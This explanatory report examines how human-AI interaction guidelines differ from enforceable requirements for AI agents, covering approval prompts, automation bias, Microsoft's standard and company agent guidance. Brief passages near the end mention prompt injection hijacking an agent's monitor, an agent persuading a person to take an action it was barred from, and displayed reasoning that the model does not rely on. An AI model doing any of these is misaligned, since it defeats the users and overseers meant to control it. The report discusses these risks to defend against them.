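# Human-AI interaction guidelines and enforceable requirements for AI agents

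## What design guidelines are and what makes a requirement enforceable

Human-AI interaction guidelines are published advice on how an AI product should behave toward its users, including what it should tell them, when it should ask before acting, and how they can correct it or switch it off. Companies and industry consortia write them, and a developer faces no penalty for ignoring them. An enforceable requirement is a duty that someone other than the developer can check, with consequences for breaching it. The two are easy to confuse because they can use nearly the same words.

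The distinction between guidelines and enforceable requirements matters more now that AI products act as well as answer. A chatbot replies to a query and waits, while an AI agent uses software tools to take actions, over several steps, toward a goal a person has set. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes agents as carrying out many steps without a person's direct involvement, during which they may delete files or move money. Design advice for agents is therefore about preventing losses, not just making software courteous, so it matters whether anyone has to follow it.

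### Who decides what the agent does

Suppose someone asks an agent to book a trip to a conference in Lisbon for under €600. The agent searches for flights, picks one, fills in the passport details, pays with a stored card and reserves a hotel. How much control the traveller keeps over these steps depends on choices the product's designers made beforehand.

Disclosure covers whether the traveller knows that the agent can use the card and can find out afterwards what it bought. With a preview, the agent shows the itinerary and the total price before it commits to anything. With approval, the agent cannot pay until the traveller agrees, and the message in which it asks is called an approval prompt. Designers can only partly provide undo, because the agent's interface cannot make a non-refundable fare refundable. A stop control halts the agent midway, but this helps less if the agent has already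 paid for the flight and has not yet found a hotel.

All five serve human oversight, the ability of a person to monitor, interpret, override or stop an AI system, but they do not all give the person the same role. An agent buying a ticket might ask the traveller "Pay €412? Yes or no," or it might say "Paying €412 in 30 seconds. Cancel?" If the traveller doesn't respond, the agent buys the ticket only in the second case. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the first arrangement a gate, where the human is "in the loop" and the system cannot complete the action until a person approves it. They call the second a switch, where the human is "on the loop" and can intervene in a process that runs anyway.

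Baum and Laux also classify switches by timing. The traveller might watch the agent work and step in, or read the month-end card statement and change the settings for next time. They might also set limits in advance, such as the €600 cap or a list of permitted airlines, and then leave the agent alone. Baum and Laux suggest that limits set in advance may remain workable for agents that act too fast for anyone to follow.

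Under this definition, a compulsory sign-off counts as a human in the loop however carelessly the person signs, because the phrase describes the person's position in the process rather than the quality of the check. Usage also varies. Mitchell and colleagues use "human in the loop" for a wider range of participation, including people who label training data. Anyone who meets the phrase in a rule therefore has to look at what the rule requires the person to do.

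### When an agent should ask

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, set out twelve principles for software that shares the initiative with its user, sometimes acting on its own and sometimes asking first. Several resemble current advice on agents: software should ask when the user's goal is uncertain, be easy to start and stop, limit the harm from wrong guesses, and prefer "doing less" but doing it correctly. Horvitz built the principles into LookOut, a program that read incoming email and offered to put meetings in the calendar. When LookOut could not determine the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week instead of guessing.

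The principles rested on a small piece of decision theory. LookOut estimated the probability *p* that the user wanted its help. Let *b* be the benefit of acting when the user wants the action, and *c* the harm of acting when the user does not, each compared with doing nothing. Acting is better than doing nothing when *p* is above *c* / (*b* + *c*). For the Lisbon trip, using invented numbers, if a wrong non-refundable ticket does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the agent should be more than 90% sure before it buys. If the fare allows free cancellation and a mistake does only a quarter as much harm as a right ticket does good, the threshold falls to 20%, so an undo option lowers the confidence an agent needs.

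Horvitz then added asking as a third option, which splits the single threshold in two. The software does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one. Suppose that the bother of a question equals a tenth of the value of a right booking to the traveller, and that the answer is always correct. The agent should then ask about the non-refundable ticket when its confidence is between 10% and about 99%, and about the cancellable one when its confidence is between 10% and 60%.

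This is still a good way to think about approval prompts, and it explains why requiring an agent to ask before *every* action is a poor rule. But an agent's mistake can cost the user a fare, while LookOut's mistakes took a few clicks to fix. The arithmetic for the Lisbon trip also depends on the person reading the question before answering it.

### Why people make poor supervisors

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that when designers automated the ordinary work of process plants, they left operators with the tasks they could not automate, chiefly watching the machine and taking over when it failed. People are bad at both. Citing earlier vigilance experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because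 people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Where a plant installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the person told to check those decisions has "an impossible task". The skills needed for a takeover also decay from disuse, so the most reliable systems, which need intervention least often, may need the most spending on operator training.

Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to agents, whose users have to supervise a stream of intermediate steps while trying to do their own work. Their paper is a position paper, and much of its direct evidence on agents is early, but the mechanism does not depend on anything specific to chemical plants.

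Bainbridge's operators mostly watched. A person who has to approve each action is more involved, but faces two other problems. The first is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured this bias. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and twelve of the remaining forty were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated, so the figures do not carry over to any real product. But the radiologists were trained specialists with the evidence in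 front of them, and so were in a much better position than a traveller looking at a fare.

The other problem is approval fatigue, in which users pay less attention as they answer more approval prompts. Automation bias, by contrast, can affect even the first prompt. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect habit or deadline pressure, and is weak evidence that the user trusts the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity and Anthropic, which both sell agents, identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. Yet the commercial agents reviewed in *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) still rely heavily on asking the user, and often the only alternative they offer is an automatic reviewer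 that the user has little control over.

Researchers who study security warnings found years ago that few people read the permission screens that appear when they install an app. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds a difficulty particular to agents, which is that the action itself may not contain the information a person needs to judge it. For example, "Pay €412 to the airline?" looks fine even if the agent misread the date of the conference three steps earlier.

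### From advice to statute

A rule such as "ask before paying" can take several forms, and its force depends on the form much more than on the wording.

| Form | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Published advice | No one | Nothing |
| Internal company rule | The company's own staff | Whatever the company decides, such as a delayed launch |
| Technical specification | Anyone who claims to conform to it | The claim is false, and the product may not work with others |
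| Contract term | The parties to the contract | Withheld payment, damages or termination |
| Harmonised standard | No one directly | The maker loses a legal presumption in its favour |
| Statute | Everyone in the class it names | Fines, or an order to change or withdraw the product |

Harmonised standards are unusual because they are voluntary but have legal effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) defines any standard as a specification "with which compliance is not compulsory", and a harmonised standard as a European standard that a standards body adopts at the European Commission's request to support a law. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a harmonised standard, products that meet it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Under this "presumption of conformity", the European Commission explains, the authorities have to prove that a product does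 not comply.

Verbs such as "shall" and "must" mean different things in different kinds of document. In the drafting rules for international standards, ISO/IEC (2021) reserve "shall" for requirements, which are criteria that can be verified objectively and that allow no deviation if someone claims to conform. "Should" marks a recommendation, and "must" states facts outside the standard, such as the law of nature that fish must maintain a balance of salt and water. In internet specifications, "must" does express a requirement. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) gives "must" and "shall" the same absolute meaning, while "should" allows a developer to depart for good reason after weighing the consequences. Neither "shall" nor "must" creates a legal duty by itself. According to ISO/IEC, a standard obliges no one to follow it, but a law or contract that refers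 to it can.

In a statute, "shall" creates a duty. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, high-risk systems, the categories subject to the Act's strictest duties, "shall be designed" so that people can oversee them "effectively". ISO/IEC forbid phrases like "sufficiently strong" in a standard because no test can settle whether they are met, and the same objection would apply to "effectively". Legislators are free to use such terms, but someone else then has to work out what to measure.

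### Five questions, and a sixth about origins

To find out whether a piece of guidance has become an enforceable requirement, it helps to put the same questions to every text:

1. Whom does it bind?
2. In what words?
3. What test decides whether they have complied?
4. Who checks?
5. What happens to those who fail?

The EU AI Act distinguishes the provider, which supplies an AI system, from the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. If an employer buys the travel agent software for its staff, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. Someone who uses the same software to book a family holiday is neither, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

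A sentence in a design guide such as "The agent should ask before it spends money" is only a recommendation. It binds no one, and it includes no way to check compliance and no penalty for a violation. An employer can make much the same idea enforceable without legislation by writing it into the purchase contract, which binds the supplier, as "The agent shall not submit a payment without a recorded approval from the traveller." The employer's auditor can then compare a sample of payments with the log of approvals, and the contract can let the employer withhold fees if any approvals are missing.

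The auditor can verify that somebody clicked, but testing whether the traveller read the prompt is much harder. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes a related legal problem. Proving that automation bias affected a decision is difficult when, as often happens, no one can establish what the unbiased decision would have been. Checkable requirements tend to concern buttons and logs, while the danger is mostly that people don't pay attention. A rule can do well on all five questions and still not stop the traveller from agreeing to everything.

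The sixth question is whether the binding text derives from industry guidance or only resembles it. A rule is equally binding whatever its origin, but the answer matters because if laws and contracts do derive from company guidelines, companies can shape the rules they will later have to obey by publishing guidelines.

Four kinds of evidence, of very unequal strength, can help show whether a requirement came from a design guideline. The clearest is a citation. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites the 2019 paper behind Microsoft's guidelines as one of the sources of its design, and a law or its official explanatory papers could do the same. Drafting records, such as successive drafts and consultation responses, can show when a phrase entered a text and who proposed it. Shared wording is stronger evidence the more unusual it is. An identical list in the same order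 would be good evidence, but a stop button is very weak evidence because Horvitz wanted easy termination in 1999 and factory machines had emergency stops long before that. Dates can rule out a guideline as the source if it came after the requirement, but an earlier date doesn't prove that it was the source.

Automation bias is a useful test of the method because the term appears in Article 14. Laux and Ruschemeier traced it to the Commission's draft of 21 April 2021 and found little in the legislative history to explain why the drafters included it. Microsoft's guidelines were published two years before the draft, early enough to have influenced it. But psychologists had been writing about automation bias in aviation well before either, and both the company and the legislator could have taken the term from them. On this evidence, the term comes from psychology, and nothing shows that the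 drafters took it from a company's guidelines.

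## Microsoft's eighteen guidelines and its internal standard

Microsoft researchers published eighteen guidelines for human-AI interaction in 2019 as advice to designers anywhere. In 2022, the company released a version of its Responsible AI Standard, which sets rules for its own product teams. Microsoft made only part of the advice a requirement, though the company that wrote the advice ought to be the easiest place for that to happen. The 2022 Standard requires teams to build in human oversight and test it, but following the guidelines is optional.

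### How the researchers made the guidelines

In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019) condensed about twenty years of scattered advice in four phases. They began with 168 recommendations from industry, public articles and academic papers. Three of the researchers sorted these into 35 concepts. They kept twenty, discarding any that were too vague to design for ("build trust"), too specific to one kind of product ("establish that the bot is not human") or not particular to AI.

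In the second phase, eleven members of the team each spent an hour looking for examples of the twenty draft guidelines in AI products. They merged or dropped guidelines that rarely turned up, and some of these changes matter for agents. The draft had separate guidelines on "informing the user when to take control" and on falling back to a human. The team found few examples of either and merged both into a broader guideline about uncertainty. It also dropped the advice to "be especially conservative in the beginning" because nobody could find an example of it in any of the products.

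The final list also omits Horvitz's rule of weighing costs and benefits before acting, even though eight of the eighteen guidelines correspond to Horvitz's 1999 principles. Amershi and colleagues wanted guidelines that a designer could check by inspecting the interface, and the decision whether to act happens deeper in the system. Omitting the rule was sensible for a music recommender, but whether to act is the most important decision for an agent with a stored payment card.

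For the third phase, the team recruited 49 practitioners, mostly designers and researchers, to test the list on 20 popular products, two of them Microsoft's. Each participant took one feature of one product, such as route planning in a navigation app, and judged whether each guideline applied to it. If a guideline applied, they gave examples of the feature following or breaking it and rated how clearly it did so. After cleaning the data, the researchers had 313 examples of features following a guideline, 277 of features breaking one, 89 neutral ratings and 106 judgments that a guideline did not apply. The researchers had asked for examples of both kinds and paid extra for examples with screenshots, so the 277 violations do not show how often the products broke the guidelines.

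Three guidelines stood out as relevant but often broken: making clear how well the system works, explaining why it acted as it did, and giving users global controls. These failures make oversight harder, because a person supervising an agent needs to know how often it errs and why it acted, and needs some way to limit it.

In the last phase, eleven experts compared the old and new wording of nine revised guidelines and preferred the new wording for eight.

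The testing showed that designers could understand the guidelines and recognise them in real products, but not that products which follow them are safer, or even better liked. None of the tested features was much like today's agents, and the closest was probably a voice assistant creating a reminder.

### The guidelines on control

The researchers grouped the guidelines by when they apply.

| Stage | Guidelines |
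|---|---|
| Initially | 1. Make clear what the system can do<br>2. Make clear how well the system can do what it can do |
| During interaction | 3. Time services based on context<br>4. Show contextually relevant information<br>5. Match relevant social norms<br>6. Mitigate social biases |
| When wrong | 7. Support efficient invocation<br>8. Support efficient dismissal<br>9. Support efficient correction<br>10. Scope services when in doubt<br>11. Make clear why the system did what it did |
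| Over time | 12. Remember recent interactions<br>13. Learn from user behavior<br>14. Update and adapt cautiously<br>15. Encourage granular feedback<br>16. Convey the consequences of user actions<br>17. Provide global controls<br>18. Notify users about changes |

Five of the guidelines deal most directly with a person's control over the system. Under Guideline 8, designers should make unwanted services easy to dismiss or ignore. One participant said a shopping site did this by placing recommendations low on the page, where shoppers could scroll past them. This works for suggestions because ignoring them has no consequences, but an agent halfway through a booking will carry on if the traveller ignores it, so it needs a stop control.

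Guideline 9 covers ways to "edit, refine, or recover" when the system is wrong. One voice assistant followed it by showing the reminder it had just created with an edit option underneath. For an agent, the guideline would include undoing an action, as far as the airline allows.

Guideline 10 is the closest of the eighteen to an approval prompt. A system that is unsure of the user's goals should either ask what the user means or do less. An autocomplete feature followed it by offering three or four words instead of inserting one, and Horvitz's LookOut did much the same by showing a whole week. But the guideline applies only when the system is unsure what the user wants, regardless of the stakes. It doesn't require an agent that is confident but wrong about the date of the Lisbon conference to ask before buying a non-refundable ticket. One participant also pointed out that the guideline is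 hard to check without some knowledge of the mechanisms behind the interface.

Under Guideline 11, the user can get an explanation of what the system did after it acts. One navigation app met this guideline by labelling its chosen route the fastest, while another broke it by calling its route the "best" without giving criteria. Under Guideline 17, the user can decide what the system monitors and how it behaves in general, whereas Guideline 9 covers individual mistakes. The traveller's €600 cap and list of permitted airlines would both be global controls under Guideline 17.

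The eighteen guidelines do not include getting the user's approval before an expensive or irreversible action. Amershi and colleagues acknowledged that high-risk or highly regulated areas, including financial systems, might need specialised guidelines.

### How users respond when a product follows the guidelines

In *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys* (2023), Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues tested how following each guideline changes what users think of a product. Three of the four authors worked at Microsoft, and two had helped write the guidelines. The team ran eighteen studies, one per guideline. Each used factorial surveys, in which participants read short scenarios that differ in controlled ways and then answer questions about them.

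Each participant read about two fictional office products, Kelso and Ione, which were alike except that one followed the guideline and the other broke it. The researchers told some participants that both products worked well most of the time, and others that they worked well only sometimes. Participants rated each product on seven-point scales for trust, perceived quality and feelings such as being in control, then chose the one they would rather use.

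The researchers recruited 1,300 people through Amazon's crowdsourcing platform. They discarded the studies of Guidelines 2 and 16 because the scenarios did not convey the intended difference. In the other sixteen studies, 1,043 participants passed the attention checks, and 904 of them (87%) preferred the product that followed the guideline. The results for the five guidelines on control were as follows.

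| Guideline | What only the compliant product offered | Preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Dismissal | A button to dismiss slide-design suggestions | 56 of 61 (92%) |
| 9. Correction | The ability to change a suggested layout after choosing it | 56 of 60 (93%) |
| 10. Scoping when in doubt | A list of possible words, instead of one automatic guess | 62 of 66 (94%) |
| 11. Explanation | An available explanation of recommended charts | 64 of 65 (98%) |
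| 17. Global controls | A setting that marks chosen email contacts as important | 58 of 65 (89%) |

The percentages can't be used to rank the guidelines, because the studies used different scenarios. They are also not very surprising, since most people would accept a dismiss button if offered one.

The ratings are more informative. Li and colleagues reported effect sizes as generalised eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that following the guideline explains. They treated values below 0.02 as negligible and values of 0.26 or more as large. The effect on feeling in control was 0.32 for correction, 0.23 for dismissal, 0.20 for scoping and 0.10 for global controls.

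But people can feel in control without being in control. In the study of Guideline 3, on timing, one email app automatically determined when the user was too busy for notifications, and the other showed every notification as it arrived. Participants felt more in control with the first app (0.16).

More worryingly, Guideline 11 raised trust (0.14) even though the scenario only mentioned that an explanation was available and didn't include one. Trust also rose more when the AI worked less well, although the difference was too small to count as substantial. Li and colleagues warn that users may over-trust a system just because an explanation exists, even if it is uninformative. Following Guideline 11 could therefore make automation bias worse.

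One participant in the study of Guideline 17 preferred the email app without the extra setting because they expected that version to fail and so would watch it more closely. This is a single comment, but a safety test would have to find out whether people behave that way.

The surveys could not measure how much harm the guidelines prevent, because participants rated only the harm they expected and did not use a product in which they could catch or miss errors. Li and colleagues also chose medium-stakes office software and left out autonomous vehicles and healthcare because they thought experts should evaluate those. In *Diverse Humans and Human-AI Interaction*, Anderson, Li and colleagues (2021) split data from 1,016 participants by five cognitive styles, such as attitude to risk, to look for differences that averages can hide, but they again studied user experience.

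There is decent evidence that people like products that follow the guidelines, but these studies provide no evidence that the guidelines prevent losses. To test that, researchers would need an experiment more like the mammogram one. They would plant errors in an agent's work and count how many people catch them with and without the feature.

### Goal A5, line by line

Microsoft (2022) organised version 2 of its Responsible AI Standard as a series of goals, each with numbered requirements and usually some recommended "tools and practices". In announcing it, Microsoft (2022) defined the requirements as steps that teams "must take" and the tools and practices as resources to help them. Goal A5, on human oversight and control, applies to all of the company's AI systems and has seven requirements:

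- **A5.1:** Identify who will troubleshoot, operate, oversee and control the system, and record their responsibilities in the Impact Assessment, a document that every team completes early in development.
- **A5.2:** Identify what these people need from the system, including its interface, alerts and training materials, to understand their oversight duties and carry them out.
- **A5.3:** Design those elements or, where another company controls the interface, give that company guidance.
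- **A5.4:** Define a method, with metrics or rubrics, for evaluating whether people can perform each oversight function in "realistic conditions of system use". If another company is responsible for oversight, give it guidance on evaluation.
- **A5.5:** Define release criteria.
- **A5.6:** Run the evaluations on a near-release version and document the results.
- **A5.7:** If the system misses any criteria, agree a plan for managing the gap.

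Under A5.2, the overseers must also be able to understand the system's intended uses, how to interact with it, how to interpret its behaviour, when and how to override or interrupt it, and how to stay aware of automation bias. This list resembles one in Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which the Commission had published in draft fourteen months earlier.

A Microsoft team building the Lisbon travel agent might name the traveller and the employer's travel manager as overseers under A5.1, and choose an itinerary preview, an approval prompt and a stop button under A5.2. For A5.4, it could put the wrong date in some itineraries, ask testers to book trips while answering email, and count how many wrong bookings they approve. Its release criterion under A5.5 might be that testers catch nine errors in ten.

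This would be a real test of oversight because it would measure whether people pay attention. The phrase "realistic conditions" is the best part of Goal A5, because approval fatigue and automation bias arise in ordinary use, and a short demonstration to an alert tester might not reveal either.

However, the same team could comply with much less. Under A5.4, it has to show only that overseers *can* perform a function, which is easier than showing that they usually do. The Standard also sets no minimum score, so the team could choose "testers can find the stop button" as its criterion and pass easily.

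The eighteen guidelines appear only below the requirements, in Recommendation A5.3.1, which advises teams to follow them during design. A team can meet Goal A5 without following any of them, and one that follows all eighteen can still fail if its testers keep approving the wrong flights.

Requiring a result and leaving the design open is probably better than making the guidelines mandatory, provided that somebody makes sure the result is worth having. In *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design*, the post that introduced the guidelines, Microsoft wrote that it did not intend them as "a simple checklist", because designers will have to trade some off against others.

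### When a team misses its release criteria

If the travel agent's testers caught only six errors in ten, A5.7 would require the team to consult the reviewers from its Impact Assessment and to develop and document a plan for managing the gap "until it can be closed". For a Sensitive Use, the team would also have to consult Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. Microsoft currently applies that label to uses that could have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant injury, or restrict human rights. A flight-booking tool might well fall outside all of these categories.

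A5.7 does not require the team to delay the release. The Standard separately requires a review of the Impact Assessment before each new release stage, so reviewers can object, but Goal A5 gives them no explicit veto. Goal A3, on fitness for purpose, is stricter. If the evidence does not support an intended use, the team must remove that use from its customer-facing materials and alert current customers, act to close the gap, or discontinue the system. Microsoft chose to require only a plan for oversight, even though it wrote firmer consequences into the same document.

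This choice has some merit, because a team that sets its own pass mark and cannot ship if it falls short will be tempted to set a low one. But a plan to manage poor oversight after release leaves users exposed while the team carries it out.

### The newer Standard and agents

Microsoft has since "re-engineered" the Standard, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). The new version has a Developer Chapter for the AI technology the company builds and, for the first time, a Deployer Chapter for other companies' AI applications that it deploys. Core requirements apply to every model, platform service and application, while scenario requirements apply only in particular cases, including agentic AI. The report describes the Standard's structure but does not give the wording of its requirements, so it does not show whether Goal A5 remains unchanged or whether the eighteen guidelines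 are still only a recommendation.

For agents, Microsoft now puts more emphasis on controls behind the interface. Its *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) highlights agent identities, tool permissions and the monitoring of actions. According to the transparency report, the Standard also aligns with the company's security practices on access control, logging and "reliable shutdown mechanisms". These controls address part of what the 2019 guidelines left out. A permission rule can block an agent from using the payment tool however confident the agent is, and whether or not the traveller is paying attention.

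Interface controls have changed too. Microsoft describes human approval gates for "sensitive or irreversible actions". None of the eighteen guidelines makes a control depend on the stakes of an action. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork product asks for explicit approval before sensitive actions, which is a gate in Baum and Laux's terms. Browse with Copilot shows the agent's actions in real time and lets the user interrupt or take over, so it works as a switch. But these are product descriptions, and they don't show that the Standard requires either feature. Microsoft's separate design principles for agents are advice, like the eighteen guidelines.

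### Who can enforce the Standard

For Goal A5 as published in 2022, the five questions have these answers:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Microsoft's product teams; other companies receive only guidance |
| In what words? | Direct instructions such as "identify", "design" and "document" |
| What test? | An evaluation that the team designs, against criteria that the team sets |
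| Who checks? | Internal reviewers, plus the Office of Responsible AI for Sensitive Uses |
| What happens on failure? | The team writes a plan for managing the gap |

Microsoft reports nearly 2,500 internal reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, along with more than 450 Sensitive Use reviews. Over 30% of the Sensitive Use reviews concerned agents or related kinds of autonomy. These figures do not show how often a reviewer delayed or blocked a release.

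Outsiders have much less power to enforce the standard. Microsoft holds certification against ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, for products including Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot. An external auditor carries out this kind of certification, but examines the company's management processes and does not count how many wrong bookings a traveller approves. A customer who loses money because a prompt was easy to misread cannot invoke Goal A5 against Microsoft unless a contract incorporates it. Goal A5 is therefore binding inside the company, but it is not an enforceable requirement, because Microsoft checks its own compliance and can rewrite the rule.

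The Standard cites the guidelines by name twice, using the same sentence under Goal A5 and under a goal on making systems intelligible to decision-makers. Both citations are in recommendations. The mandatory text includes at least one idea, automation bias, that does not appear in any of the eighteen guidelines. The citations therefore show that the guidelines supplied the advice attached to Microsoft's rule, but they do not show how much the guidelines contributed to the rule itself.

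## What AI companies and consortia advise for agents

Microsoft's 2019 guidelines did not include asking for approval before expensive or irreversible actions. Several companies have since recommended this in guidance for agents, but they mostly leave designers to decide which actions are serious enough to need approval.

### The main texts

In its 2023 white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, OpenAI proposed seven practices, including human approval for some actions, a record of what the agent has done and a reliable way to switch it off. It also suggested cautious defaults, such as assuming that users would rather the agent didn't spend their money. OpenAI acknowledged that the practices were incomplete and followed each one with open questions. These included which actions should always need approval, how a product can give users enough context to judge them, and whether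 a minimum review time would keep approval from becoming a "rubber stamp", none of which the later guidance settles.

Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (August 2025) has five principles: human control, transparency, alignment with what users want, privacy and security. The company commits only to "aim to adhere" to them. A follow-up, *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), describes how Anthropic's products apply the principles. Users of its Claude apps can choose whether each kind of action is always allowed, needs approval or is blocked. For example, someone might let the agent read their calendar freely but make it ask before sending an invitation.

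The *Feedback + Control* chapter of Google's design manual, the People + AI Guidebook (Google PAIR), advises keeping a manual way to do the task and observes that people usually want to stay in control when the stakes are high. This is relevant to agents, but the chapter is not about them, and its examples are mostly running, music and navigation apps. Google's advice on agents themselves comes from a security paper, *Google’s Approach for Secure AI Agents*, in which Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) propose that agents must have well-defined human controllers, limited powers and observable actions.

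Two of the texts are about design. Microsoft's *UX design for agents* is an undated set of principles whose contributors include Saleema Amershi, first author of the 2019 guidelines paper. Linear, whose project-management software lets people assign tasks to agents, publishes six short rules as its *Agent Interaction Guidelines (AIG)*.

The table compares these texts on seven points. The quoted words show how firmly each company commits itself.

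| | Microsoft | Linear | OpenAI | Anthropic (2025) | Díaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure that it is an agent | Not covered | "should always disclose" | Outsiders "could demand" identification in high-stakes dealings | Not covered | Agents acting for teams "need distinct identities" |
| Visible status | "is clearly visible at all times" | "should clearly indicate" whether it is thinking, waiting, executing or finished | "could be useful" to expose all its interactions | People "need visibility" into how it solves problems | Interfaces "should be designed to promote transparency" |
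| Approval | The agent may engage the user for "an action requiring user feedback" | Not covered | Users "may need to lean" on approval for high-stakes actions | People "should retain control", particularly before high-stakes decisions | "should require explicit human confirmation" for critical or irreversible actions |
| Undo | Not covered | Not covered | Actions reviewed only afterwards "should be more easily reversible" | Not covered | Irreversible actions need confirmation first |
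| Stop | People "are in control of when the Agent is on/off" | "should step back, immediately" | Deployers "could be required" to guarantee a graceful shutdown | In Claude Code, people "can stop Claude whenever they want" | Users "must" be able to revoke the agent's authority |
| Logs | Actions "are visible and controllable" through dashboards, settings or logs | People "should be able to" inspect tool calls and reasoning | A ledger of actions "may be particularly important" | Not covered | Actions "must be observable and auditable" |
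| Who answers for the result | Not covered | Final responsibility "should always remain with a human" | Depends on the context | Not covered | Every agent "must have" defined human controllers |

Google's "must" is the strongest verb here, but its force is limited because Díaz and colleagues only propose that developers "should adopt" the principles. The principles are also very general. A reviewer on the security blog Shostack + Friends responded to "Agent powers must have limitations" with "Really? Thank you so much!" Microsoft mostly avoids verbs of obligation. It describes a well-designed agent in the present tense, then tells designers to use their best judgment.

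### Which purchases need approval

Suppose the travel agent has found the €412 flight to Lisbon. Google advises it to ask before buying a non-refundable ticket, because the purchase is irreversible. If the ticket is refundable, the agent should ask only if the payment is critical, such as a "significant" one. Anthropic's test is whether the decision is high-stakes, as when an agent finds that a company is overspending on software and the company "would likely want" to approve any cancelled subscriptions. OpenAI's example of a decision that may be too important to delegate is a payment that is both large and irreversible, which might not include even the non-refundable ticket. Microsoft does not identify which actions require the user's feedback. Designers who carefully follow different guidelines could therefore build agents that behave quite differently when buying the same ticket.

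Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil society, has tried to be more systematic. In Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, whose authors include employees of OpenAI and Microsoft, the need for safeguards depends on three factors:

- **Stakes:** how serious the consequences of a failure could be.
- **Reversibility:** how easily someone can correct the action afterwards.
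- **Affordances:** what the agent's design lets it do, such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions.

These factors are sensible, but they don't settle the Lisbon case either. Partnership on AI's illustrative tables list scheduling as low-stakes and access to sensitive financial data as high-stakes, and the travel agent does both. The tables also list financial transactions as irreversible, but actions through another company's software as reversible if that company allows them to be undone. Buying a refundable ticket through the airline's system fits both descriptions.

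The framework helps a developer decide how much automatic monitoring an agent needs, rather than when a person must approve an action. The monitor watches the agent work and, if something looks wrong, either stops it or alerts a person. This could spare the traveller many prompts, but it adds another system that can fail. OpenAI warned in 2023 that malicious instructions hidden in a web page might hijack the monitor as well as the agent.

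A €412 mistake is trivial for some employers and serious for many families, so Horvitz's arithmetic would give them different thresholds. That is a good reason not to fix one threshold for everybody. But nobody else can check a threshold that a designer sets privately. A company could keep the flexibility and still be accountable by publishing a list of the actions for which its product always requires the user's approval.

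By default, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, can read files in the folder where the user starts it, but it must ask before any action that modifies code or systems. A tester can check this rule without deciding what "high-stakes" means. Díaz and colleagues want developers to label each available action as read-only or state-changing, so that automatic controls can treat the two differently. The distinction is crude, since it puts correcting a typo in the same category as deleting a database. Claude Code's users can also grant standing permission for routine tasks.

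Even a precise rule covers only the actions it names. OpenAI pointed out that an agent barred from an action could email someone and persuade them to do it instead.

### Where the advice conflicts

Microsoft wants agents to be "largely invisible" ("occasionally invisible" in its summary of the same principles), but it also wants their status to be visible at all times. An agent can in principle satisfy both by working in the background while a dashboard shows its progress, but this helps only users who open the dashboard. For example, the travel agent could buy the ticket in the background, show the payment on a status page and record it in a log, and the traveller might still not notice the payment until the card statement arrived.

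Google advises designers both to add friction and to limit interruptions. Its guidance for web developers, web.dev's *Design AI user experiences*, recommends "light cognitive friction" to keep users alert, and having them explicitly accept or edit results before the product saves them. Google PAIR advises designers to keep requests for the user's attention "strategic, minimal", because people are often busy with something else. Mitchell and colleagues also call for friction at strategic points, to help overseers regain their awareness of what the agent is doing. A product can follow all of this advice by interrupting people only at risky steps, but the guidance doesn't specify which steps are risky.

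Companies also differ on whether users should approve single actions or whole plans. To reduce approval fatigue on long tasks, Anthropic added Plan Mode to Claude Code, in which the user reviews, edits and approves the whole plan before the agent carries it out, and can still intervene later. Reviewing one plan carefully is probably better than approving many actions carelessly. But a plan, like a prompt to approve a single action, can look fine even if the agent gets the conference date wrong. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers tend to treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. A product that relies on plan approval therefore needs to ask the user again when the agent departs from the plan or is about to take an irreversible action.

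Linear and OpenAI give conflicting advice on how an agent should stop, and the difference matters for the Lisbon trip. Linear wants an agent to step back immediately when someone asks it to. OpenAI wanted a graceful shutdown. In its example, a user switches off an agent that has sent two of five meeting invitations. OpenAI suggested that the agent prepare a fallback beforehand, such as a script that tells the two invitees the meeting may not happen. It also wanted a shutdown to reach any other agents that the first one had started. For a half-booked trip, the safest design would probably stop all new actions at once and then show the traveller what remains unfinished.

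Linear lets users inspect an agent's reasoning, which it describes as "fully transparent". OpenAI had already warned that models do not always rely on the reasoning they display, so reading it can give users a false sense of security. Anthropic says that too little detail leaves people unable to judge whether the agent is on track, that too much overwhelms them, and that it is still looking for the right level. A plain record of actions, such as "Paid €412 to the airline at 14:02", partly avoids these problems because it is short and a traveller can check it against a card statement.

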